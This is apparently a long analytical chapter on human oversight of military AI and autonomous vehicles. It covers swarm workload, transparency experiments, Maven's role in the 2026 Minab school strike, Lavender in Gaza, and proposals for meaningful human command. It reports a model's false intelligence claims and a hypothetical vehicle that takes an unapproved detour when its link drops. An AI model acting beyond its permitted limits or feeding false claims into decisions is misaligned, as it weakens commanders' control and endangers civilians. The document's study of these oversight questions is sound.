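The workload measure has weaknesses too. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average from a model for visual workload. One commander considered visual work the largest part of the job, at 35% of the total. A fixed average misses the moments when there is too much to look at, which are the most likely to cause overload. The algorithm's models also came from a laboratory task in which a person supervised a single aircraft. Stress seems to have inflated the algorithm's estimates of physical work.

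Even a perfect workload score would not measure how well a commander understood the situation. A commander who hasn't noticed that six drones are stuck may feel relaxed, as the participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment perhaps did while their aircraft circled. A better test would also measure situation awareness by asking the commander which groups were in trouble and what they were likely to do next.

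The trial is good evidence that a highly trained person can launch and redirect a large swarm by calling group tactics, but much weaker evidence that this person could supervise each vehicle's use of force.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (2024) describes Project BOAR, a newer station for directing land, air, sea and undersea vehicles in tasks such as emergency response, building inspections and threat detection. The team demonstrated it at Travis Air Force Base in California, but to measure how many vehicles one person can direct with it, researchers would have to vary the number and record what the operator misses. The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge could eventually supply such data for larger fleets.

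### Showing goals instead of vehicles

A display that shows every vehicle's speed, altitude and fuel level will probably hide important problems from a person directing many vehicles. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles over four months in 2012. They argue that a future supervisor's display should focus on the mission's goals, tasks and status instead of individual vehicles and sensors.

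For the captain at the river, the top line of the display might be "tanks at least 3 km from the bridge", followed by whether the vehicles can keep them there. A scout drone's weak battery would matter if it were the only drone watching the forest track, but hardly at all if three others could see the same ground. A display organised by vehicle would show the same battery warning in both cases.

Cook and Smallman divide an operator's work into monitoring, detecting problems, assessing them and deciding what to do. They asked 13 of the specialists to mark who performed each task at the time and who should perform it about 20 years later. The specialists said people performed nearly all the existing tasks entirely themselves. They wanted automation to do much more of the detecting and assessing, but expected people to stay more involved in choosing a course of action, especially when an event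 was critical to the mission.

Existing alerts were a poor guide to whether a pilot needed to act. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, received the same altitude warning in two different situations. In one, the aircraft was temporarily prioritizing speed and would correct its altitude on its own. In the other, a lever in the control station was in the wrong position and the aircraft would not correct itself. The system had the information to distinguish these cases, but the pilot had to look for it on separate displays.

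Operators had developed their own remedies. Some wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so they could see whether a reading had changed. One specialist said it felt as if 90% of training was about working around the system's faults. Working around such faults is a nuisance with one aircraft, but a supervisor of 20 might have to investigate several ambiguous warnings at once and would not have room on the screen to write starting values for every aircraft.

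Cook and Smallman want displays to show trends, so a supervisor can act before a reading reaches its limit. They asked eight Air Force drone instructors how quickly they would need different kinds of information. The instructors consistently wanted to see the type and severity of a problem immediately, but were willing to open another view for exact values, such as how long the problem would last.

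These interviews are better evidence about existing faults than about future needs, because the specialists had dealt with bad alerts but nobody had yet done the job they were imagining. Cook and Smallman deliberately avoided asking them to choose display formats, since people's intuitions about which displays work are often wrong. Researchers would have to test a goal-based display against a vehicle-based one to find out whether it is better.

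A display of goals can also hide too much. If a green light beside "bridge protected" depends on a drone report that is ten minutes old, the captain may be confident without good reason. The software interprets the data to choose the colour, so the captain should be able to see which vehicle supplied the report, how old it is and what would turn the light red.

Voshell and colleagues distinguish between observability, which is how well operators can see what automation is doing and where it is heading, and directability, which is how easily they can change that. A display that provides only observability might let the captain watch a vehicle make a mistake without offering a quick way to stop it. The captain would then be responsible for the mistake without having practical control over it.

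### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far a system shows its user what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Army researchers divided it into three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Barnes and colleagues describe this model and several experiments that tested it. If the tanks left the north road, the captain's display might provide:

| Level | What it shows | Example |
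|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | Two ground vehicles are moving from Hill 210 to the forest track |
| 2 | Reasons | The tanks have turned onto the track, and the vehicles have to keep them away from the bridge |
| 3 | Predicted outcome | The vehicles should arrive four minutes before the tanks |

The display could also show how uncertain the prediction is. The four-minute prediction might be right only if nobody has mined the track, for example, and the captain may know something about that. Without the reason and the prediction, the captain could see that the vehicles were moving but would have to work out whether the move was sensible.

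Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with a simplified version of the display from IMPACT, a U.S. military research project on defending a coastal base with air, ground and sea vehicles. In IMPACT, the operator calls a play in response to something suspicious, such as a boat approaching the shore. A planning program chooses the vehicles and their routes, and the operator can accept the plan, adjust it or pick another.

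The experiment had 24 scenarios, eight at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, participants saw only the program's actions and plans. The middle level added its reasons, and the highest also added its predictions and their uncertainty. In every scenario, participants chose between two plans, one of which the program recommended. Alerts supported the program's choice in 63% of the scenarios and the alternative in 37%, so always following the program would have been a mistake.

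Performance improved as the display showed more information. Participants who saw reasons for the program's plan were less likely to accept it when it was wrong or reject it when it was right. They gave the program higher trust ratings when they also saw predictions. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow them down.

In a follow-up experiment, Stowers and colleagues tested the effect of showing uncertainty separately from the rest of the prediction. The uncertainty information improved participants' decisions, especially their ability to reject the program's plan when the alternative was right, but this time their trust ratings did not rise significantly.

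Experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad gave less consistent results. In the first, explaining the robot's reasons raised trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not. In the second, showing predictions improved trust and situation awareness, but showing uncertainty again did not help. Barnes and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear when showing uncertainty helps. The squad's soldiers may have too little time to use a probability, while someone comparing two plans at a desk can weigh it.

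These experiments support transparency for choices between plans, but comparing two plans with clear alerts is easier than commanding drones in battle when they report conflicting tank positions. The explanations also have to be accurate. If the planner marks a track as clear because a drone sent an old picture, a well-written explanation may make the mistake more convincing.

### Does more trust mean better decisions?

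According to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, an explanation can raise people's trust in a system without improving their judgement. Researchers therefore have to measure people's decisions as well as ask how much they trust the system.

Even the percentage of correct decisions can mislead. Suppose a program is right 63% of the time, as in the first base-defence experiment, and people who cannot tell whether its plan is right accept it 60% of the time. They will choose correctly about 53% of the time. If a persuasive but useless explanation leads them to accept 80% of its plans, their accuracy will rise to about 58%. They will seem to decide better, although they now accept 80% of the bad plans instead of 60%.

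Mercado's result is stronger than this because people made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Blind trust would have reduced wrongful rejections but increased wrongful acceptances. Buyers of these systems should ask for both error rates and how often the program was right in the test. If it was nearly always right, a single accuracy score would show very little about the users' judgement.

Explanations also have to be short. In the RoboLeader convoy experiments, brief written reasons helped operators avoid relying on the program when they shouldn't, but superfluous information worsened their performance. The same display won't suit everyone, because experience with video games, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's attention all affected how well people worked with the program. Armies could adapt training and displays to these differences, or choose operators who are good at the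 job.

The fan-out formula can help estimate whether an explanation is worth the time it takes to read. Suppose reading it adds ten seconds to each 30-second interaction at the river. If nothing else changes, the captain's fan-out falls from 5 to about 4.5. But if the explanation also helps the captain notice problems sooner, and cuts the average wait from 45 seconds to 20, the fan-out rises to 300 ÷ (40 + 20) + 1, or 6. An explanation might save that much time if it appears when a vehicle abandons its hill, but probably not if it appears for every routine turn.

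## What has AI-assisted targeting in war shown about human judgement?

War puts people's judgement of a machine's advice under much more pressure than an experiment does, but it is harder to know which decisions were wrong because the evidence is often secret or disputed. The United States used an AI-assisted system called Maven to plan strikes in its 2026 war against Iran. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab.

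### How Maven turns sensor data into a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, became the main partner. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources in 2024.

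A possible target that appears during an operation goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks objects in satellite images and drone video with a yellow box | Confirm or reject the label |
| Select | Shows other intelligence about the place, and nearby friendly forces and civilians | Decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
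| Match | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it, and order the strike |
| Assess | Shows images of the result | Judge the damage |

Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Language models, until recently Anthropic's Claude, search and summarise documents for Maven's users. People still make every formal decision, so Maven is a decision-support system.

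Much of the time Maven saves used to go on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that people had spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. An army can use the saved time to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it gives figures only for speed.

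### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET report (Probasco, 2024). In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. The cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

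The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a lot of manual work, such as copying data from one system to another. It does not show whether the 20 people chose targets as well as the 2,000 did. The general who championed the project judged it by how efficient targeting was. The corps fired at practice targets, so a wrong choice killed nobody, and no enemy was hiding among civilians. The figure of 20 also leaves out the 21 or more companies that built and adjusted the software, some of which had engineers working beside the soldiers.

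Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people worked only on this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If a single commander had to approve them all, each would get 3.6 seconds.

The exercises also gave some encouraging evidence about human judgement. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. This attention mattered because Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. The software has improved a great deal since then. But these soldiers had used it for months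 with its developers nearby and could see when it mislabelled something, whereas a user has no such sign that a record is out of date.

### The strike on Minab

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary, stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security describes three strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room.

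A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in the Minab strike, and other counts go up to at least 175, including about 120 children. The mission also found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon has published no findings of its own. Central Command's investigators submitted their report in April, but the Pentagon had still not released it by late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. According to Amnesty International USA, a Senate committee has voted to limit the defence secretary's travel budget until he releases the report. Outsiders therefore know about the causes mostly from leaks,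 which may be selective.

### Old data

The leaked accounts are most consistent about the data. In July, 25 Democratic senators summarised them in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). According to the letter, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The senators were repeating press reports, so their letter doesn't independently confirm them.

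The change was not hard to discover. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Maven's main attraction is that it combines many sources, but this doesn't help if the relevant source isn't connected. Combining them may even do harm, because a commander looking at a single map drawn from well over a hundred sources could easily assume it includes everything the military knows.

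### What did the machine contribute?

Accounts differ on the role AI played. In March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame and that early speculation about AI had been wrong. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, and would have come from a list Central Command had built up over decades. They said the military would have taken the site off the list if anyone had recorded the school.

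Later reports described a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The unreleased review reportedly named reliance on Maven as one cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the reported findings, because it mentions only the AI system.

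Both accounts could be true. If the database listed the site as a naval facility, Maven could have processed the data correctly and still recommended the site because the record was false. If a vision model had instead mistaken a school for a barracks, engineers could retrain it, but retraining would not correct a false record.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare images and search public information on a scale that people can't. That is a good reason to check targets with software, but the software in use may still have contributed to the mistake. Computer vision could have compared old and new images of the site, but only if a reviewer had asked for it, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

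Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but he thought it had obeyed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he can't know whether the military obeyed the principle without knowing how it used the models, which seems right. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a person made the final decision. He is probably correct, but that would not show what the person who approved the strike knew or checked.

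In another case, the error seems to have come from an AI model. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a report about an intelligence analysis that a person wrote using a model's false claims. At Minab, the false information was already in a human database. But in both cases the mistake reached decision-makers looking like finished human work, which would have made it harder to question.

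### How long could anyone look?

Reviewers normally look at deliberate targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. Press reports cited in the senators' letter say the system warned users that the intelligence was old, but that they ignored the warnings for "expediency". Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review a target.

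The military has not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets, so any estimate of the time they had depends on assumptions. Suppose there were exactly 1,000 targets and the reviewers did nothing else. The corps' cell of 20, working in two 12-hour shifts, would have ten people on duty at any moment. The table gives the total working time available for each target, depending on when the reviewing took place:

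| People on duty | During the 24 hours of strikes | In the 48 hours before | In three weeks of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 5 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 50 hours |

Several people usually have to check each target. If an analyst, an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander split the 14 minutes equally, each would have about three and a half minutes, and even less if they also examined targets they rejected.

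However, the first column probably doesn't apply to Minab. The site had been on a list for years, and the senators say the administration spent weeks planning the war. Even a small team would have had time for an internet search. Reviewers could also have used the warnings to choose which targets to check. If 300 of the 1,000 targets had carried a warning, ten people on duty for 48 hours could have spent 96 minutes on each. So the decision to go ahead without resolving the warnings explains the failure better than the speed of the first day's strikes.

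Speed matters more for targets that a force finds during the fighting, because nobody has reviewed them beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which would give ten people on duty 42 minutes for each target. This is longer than on the first day, but it may have to cover everything from identifying the object to estimating who else is in the building.

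Extra time helps only if reviewers consult information that the recommendation was not based on. A reviewer who spends an hour checking a recommendation against the database that produced it will find that they agree. This problem differs from automation bias, because even a careful and sceptical person would approve the target if every source on the screen repeated the same outdated entry.

Striking more targets also leads to more mistaken strikes, even if the quality of review stays the same. If 1% of the entries on a list are wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one wrong place, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit ten. To keep the number of mistaken strikes at one, the larger force would need reviewers who caught 90% of the wrong entries.

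The staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on preventing civilian casualties, had fallen from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon's own watchdog found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures against civilian harm, as The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) describes. The finding is official, but it concerns the whole department and can't show that a larger staff would have caught this particular target.

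### Lavender in Gaza

In Israel's war in Gaza, the main issue was the machine's inference. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely individual men were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

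According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names showed that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said such systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

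The officers and the army disagree about what the software did and how carefully people checked its output. The officers were anonymous, and six people may not represent a whole army. But the army's reply describes what analysts were supposed to do, which does not refute the officers' accounts of what happened in practice. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would be much better evidence than either account.

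If the officers' figures are right, the review could hardly have worked. With 37,000 names and an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 people would have been listed wrongly. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that a target was male would catch the women on the list but not the men the system had wrongly linked to an armed group. To catch those errors, an analyst would have needed separate evidence about each man and time to read it.

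### Are they the right targets?

A target can also be lawful and correctly identified but not worth striking. By July, Central Command had reportedly told Washington that it had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran, yet the war continued. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, made a similar point at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Commanders can't answer this question by counting the targets struck, because the answer depends on what they want the strikes to achieve.

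After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help if the software looks for evidence that a target is wrong in sources outside the targeting database, such as school websites, new satellite images and analysts' old notes. Software that only checked whether a target matched its database entry would have approved the school as a target.

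Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures can speed up these errors. He wants armed forces to assess the results of operations that use AI, and says they rarely ask for features that would protect civilians. Armed forces could also test their reviewers before a war. The organisers of an exercise like Scarlet Dragon could add old military sites that are now schools or clinics to the target list, keep the evidence of the change in a separate system, and count how many of these sites the reviewers remove.

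## Should people supervise, command through intent or reason alongside the machine?

A person probably approved the strike on Minab, so requiring a human to make the final decision was not enough to prevent it. Researchers disagree about what people must do to make a real difference. Supervisors do most of their work while the machine is acting, and commanders who rely on intent do most of theirs beforehand. People who reason alongside a machine help form the judgement behind the action.

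### Setting bounds and stepping in

The best-known standard for supervision is meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough knowledge of a weapon system, and enough power to intervene, to answer for its use. It came from the fear that autonomous weapons might operate over a wide area for a long time with no supervisor to turn to. Nobody has agreed on a precise definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that existing definitions tend to share:

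- Operators have the training and the clear, reliable information to make good decisions about the weapon.
- They can change what it is doing, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target, with enough time to understand the situation first.
- Good design and extensive testing make its behaviour predictable.
- Someone is accountable at every stage, from the first concept to the weapon's retirement.

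The list is useful because a weapon can satisfy one element and fail the others. Patriot crews in 2003 could veto a launch, so the system would have passed a test that covered only whether someone could stop the weapon. But the Army had trained the crews badly, automatic mode gave them only seconds, and the software misclassified aircraft.

A proposal from the National Defense University would change what supervisors do. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) focuses mainly on contests over what people believe, in which the situation keeps changing while a headquarters deliberates. According to the paper, machines now gather data at the start of a decision cycle and carry out orders at the end, while people work continuously in between. The headquarters observes the situation only a few times, mostly early on, so its assessment may be out of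 date before anyone acts on it.

Murray and colleagues would move people from working inside the cycle to supervising all of it. People would set the intent, the limits and the criteria for using force. Machines would sense, interpret and execute at their own speed, and check the situation much more often. A person would still take direct control at the point of decision, because giving machines that control would gain speed but lose accountability.

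A column of tanks moving at 20 km/h travels about 6.3 km in the 19 minutes that people typically took to write a plan in DASH 3. If software revised the plan every minute, the tanks would move only about 330 metres between revisions. But if a commander then took five minutes to approve the plan, the tanks would move another 1.7 km. The software would remove most of the delay, and the commander's decision would become the slowest step.

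### Is supervision too slow?

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the most decisive early battles of a war, and that any country that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. The prediction assumes AI that can do every cognitive task as well as people can, which Lacey expects by 2035 even on cautious assumptions. Lacey still thinks officers will need to understand war as deeply as they can.

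The argument is strongest where seconds matter and both sides have fast machines, as in missile defence, and weaker when applied to whole wars. Lacey cites the pace of the first strikes on Iran to show what faster targeting makes possible, but the war continued long after those strikes. Speed helps a force carry out its choices, some of which may be bad.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, who co-wrote the National Defense University proposal, raise a different problem in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They call it "as obvious as it is wrong" to rely on human approval before a machine uses lethal force. By the time the request for approval arrives, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Suppose software moves all the captain's vehicles to the wrong hill at 0500, and the request to fire reaches the captain at 0610. The captain can refuse,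 but can't get the vehicles to the right hill in time. Requiring approval for every earlier step would solve this, but would lose the speed that made automation attractive.

Supervision also needs a working radio link, which the enemy can attack. Supervisors can reduce both problems by settling more questions in advance, so that they have less to decide during the fight. But the more they settle in advance, the more their job resembles command through intent.

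### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". A commander would state an intent and delegate authority within it, and the machine would select its own actions to achieve the result. They think it is contradictory to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them so tightly that a person can oversee everything they do. They would also have armies assess accountability through the rules, training and chain of command of a whole unit, whereas meaningful human control focuses on whether an individual can understand and override the machine.

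To see how far mission command applies to machines, they revised a set of verdicts that Robert Bunker had published in 2020:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it can't trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | It can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
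| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies goals and limits for its planning |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | The orders give the result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | It can solve local problems that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate risks and compare them |

The last verdict seems too generous. A machine can estimate that a route has a 10% chance of failure, but only the commander can accept that risk, which means deciding that the goal is worth it and answering for the result. The four upgrades from "yes and no" also rest partly on a story that Hepworth and colleagues wrote about a machine that does not yet exist.

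In the story, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and urgently needing surgery. Enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander uses an autonomous ground vehicle. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey.

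On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2% to 3%, and reports this to the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's report doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves the decision once the link returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

The vehicle did the right thing. If the journey was supposed to take an hour, the vehicle exceeded its limit by just over a minute, whereas waiting at the tree might have killed the soldier. But the rule it followed, which relaxes some limits when the link fails, would be dangerous in an armed vehicle because an enemy could trigger it by jamming the radio. The armed vehicles on Hill 210 had the opposite rule, to hold their position and not fire if they lost contact. Both rules make sense, because the ambulance's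 likely mistake would lose a few minutes, while the armed vehicles' would kill someone.

### Is a machine too literal to command?

One objection to command through intent is that a machine may follow the wording of an order but miss its purpose. A vehicle that followed its orders literally would have waited at the fallen tree for an answer. *MA-Bench* showed that language models often miss what an order leaves unstated.

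Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, replies from experience that AI agents can receive intent, although Nichols learned how to give it only after some failures. Nichols runs dozens of agents that look for underpriced computer hardware to buy. This is a hobby in which a misunderstood order costs only money, so it is weak evidence about commanding weapons.

Nichols argues more convincingly that commanders should get to know such subordinates by testing them on real mission tasks, because an overall measure of ability can hide strange gaps. In one set of tests, the model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed both attempts at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders can't assume that a machine that handles a hard job well can also handle an easy one, as they usually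 can with an officer. Nichols also accepts that giving an agent an order does not make it answerable, so the commander has to take responsibility for all of the risk.

### Orders signed in advance

In an earlier chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) relies less on the machine's judgement. She starts by pointing out that some autonomous systems act too fast for anyone to follow, such as software that responds to a cyberattack, while others are so slow that supervisors stop paying attention, such as an undersea drone that spends weeks crossing deep water. Practice can speed up simple reactions, but careful ethical reasoning still takes time.

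Devitt therefore proposes that commanders do that reasoning beforehand and record it in an advance control directive. A commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down the fast systems and speeding up the slow ones so that a person could judge each choice. The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can operate in and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the logs the machine must keep. The planners would also have to decide what the machine should leave undone, for example whether an undersea drone should help people on a stranded boat if this would reveal its position.

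The model is the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt acknowledges that such directives have helped in some cases, but that much evidence suggests they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody discussed. War is at least as hard to predict. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for.

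The two kinds of directive also differ morally, because a patient accepts a risk to his or her own body, while a commander's directive mostly creates risks for other people, who have not agreed to them. But the comparison does support requiring a commander's directive to be informed and carefully considered. Courts give more weight to a patient's wishes after repeated, well-informed conversations with doctors than after a single talk. Similarly, a commander who has only ticked boxes, or who received misleading information, has not really authorised what the machine does.

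The two versions of meaningful human command imply different responses to the fallen tree. Devitt sees an advantage in a machine being unable to depart from the actions its directive authorises, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want it to depart from a limit when the intent requires it. A directive could have allowed longer detours whenever the link was down, but only if someone had thought of that case. Strict directives therefore suit weapons better than ambulances, because it is often safer for a weapon to do nothing in an unforeseen situation.

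### Authority written into software

Annett and Giordano's alternative is Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, which builds the commander's authority into the software as limits and weights. They arrange a system's behaviour along a spectrum. At the low-frequency end are things that should change slowly, such as the commander's intent and the rules on using force. At the high-frequency end are quick reactions to local events. If *A* is the behaviour the system would produce by itself and *W* is the weight given to each frequency *f*, the behaviour that results is roughly:

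> *S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

Each weight can be adjusted separately, like the bands on a stereo equaliser. At the river, the weight on "keep tanks away from the bridge" might always be 1. The weight on quick reactions might be 0.9 in open country and 0.3 near the farmhouse, so the vehicles would react more cautiously where a family might be living.

The idea is appealing because the commander's priorities would shape every step, not just the last. But a behaviour's speed doesn't reliably show whether it needs restraint. Braking for a mine and firing at a figure in a window are both quick reactions, and restraining both would make the vehicle less likely to shoot someone but more likely to hit a mine. The designers would need separate weights for different kinds of action, so they would again have to choose numbers that no commander has stated. Breaking Defense reports no test results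 for the model.

An earlier version, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), gave people more to do during an operation. It called for compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and for logs that investigators could audit. It also warned that when systems choose and carry out their own actions, responsibility is spread across everyone who designed, approved and used them. Encoding authority in software could easily make this worse. If a vehicle fires at the farmhouse because the building's weight was set to 0.3 instead of 0.2, the commander, the programmer and the official who certified the software can blame one another. The checkpoints are therefore worth keeping wherever there is time for them.

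### Reasoning alongside the machine

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI changes who does the thinking in a headquarters. Staff officers used to collect reports, compare them and assemble a picture of the battle. Software now does much of this and sometimes also suggests an explanation, so the staff can spend more time testing the picture.

He illustrates this with enemy armoured vehicles in a valley. Software detects that they are spaced too far apart for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The soldiers think the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They tell the software to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation, while it searches old reports for similar cases. Each new piece of evidence changes the assessment. The general in the desert reasoned in much the same way.

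Pfaff thinks people need to take part in this reasoning because a machine's record can't show that its plans are sound. If software labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can check the image, but nobody can check a plan that way before trying it. The outcome is a poor test too, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false pattern can work. One program seemed very good at telling huskies from wolves, but researchers discovered that it was relying on snow in the background.

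People's plans have the same problem. During the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant left his supply lines behind and marched between two enemy forces to take Vicksburg. The plan broke the accepted rules, and even his subordinate Sherman did not see what Grant saw. It worked, but Pfaff allows that it may have been a gamble made under political pressure rather than a brilliant judgement.

The argument is convincing for plans but goes too far for forecasts. If a program makes hundreds of predictions, researchers can check whether the events it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The forecasting contests and the RAID experiments compared predictions with what happened. A good record on such questions is a reason to take the next forecast seriously, if it concerns a similar situation and the enemy hasn't learned to exploit the program. Major battle plans are much rarer, and each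 is carried out under different conditions.

### Pfaff's three measures

Pfaff would judge the people and software together by how well they fit the environment they fight in. He divides this fit into representation, inference and adaptation.

Representation is how well the system shows what is there. In the valley, the display should show the vehicles' spacing in enough detail to reveal that it is odd, mark which reports are uncertain, and connect the vehicles to what the staff know about the enemy's habits. Some of this is easy to score. If the software flags ten anomalies, six of them real, and misses two other real ones, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Pfaff also considers the risk of gathering this information, because a headquarters that transmits a lot of data is easier for the enemy to find.

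Inference is how well the system forms and compares explanations. He suggests that people score how far each explanation accounts for the evidence, ignores it or contradicts it. Suppose the search finds radar signals from a nearby wood but no supply trucks moving forward. The staff might give 1 point where an explanation accounts for a fact, 0 where it has no bearing and −1 where the two conflict:

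| Evidence | Feint | Protecting air defences | Nothing unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spacing | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Radar signals from the wood | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| No supply trucks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **−1** |

The air-defence explanation scores highest. But an enemy staging a feint might put a decoy radar in the wood. If the staff believe that the signals come from a decoy, the radar counts as evidence for the feint instead, which then leads by 3 to 2. The ranking depends on this one judgement about deception, and the scores are useful mainly for deciding where to look next. Pfaff would also ask whether an explanation is consistent with itself and with what the staff already know, and whether it is certain enough to act on.

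Adaptation is how well the people and software learn from what happens. If a drone flies over the wood and finds an inflatable radar, the system should lower its estimate of air defences there and recheck any other conclusion based on those signals. The staff should also remember the trick. Pfaff recommends repeating all the scores in every cycle to see whether they improve.

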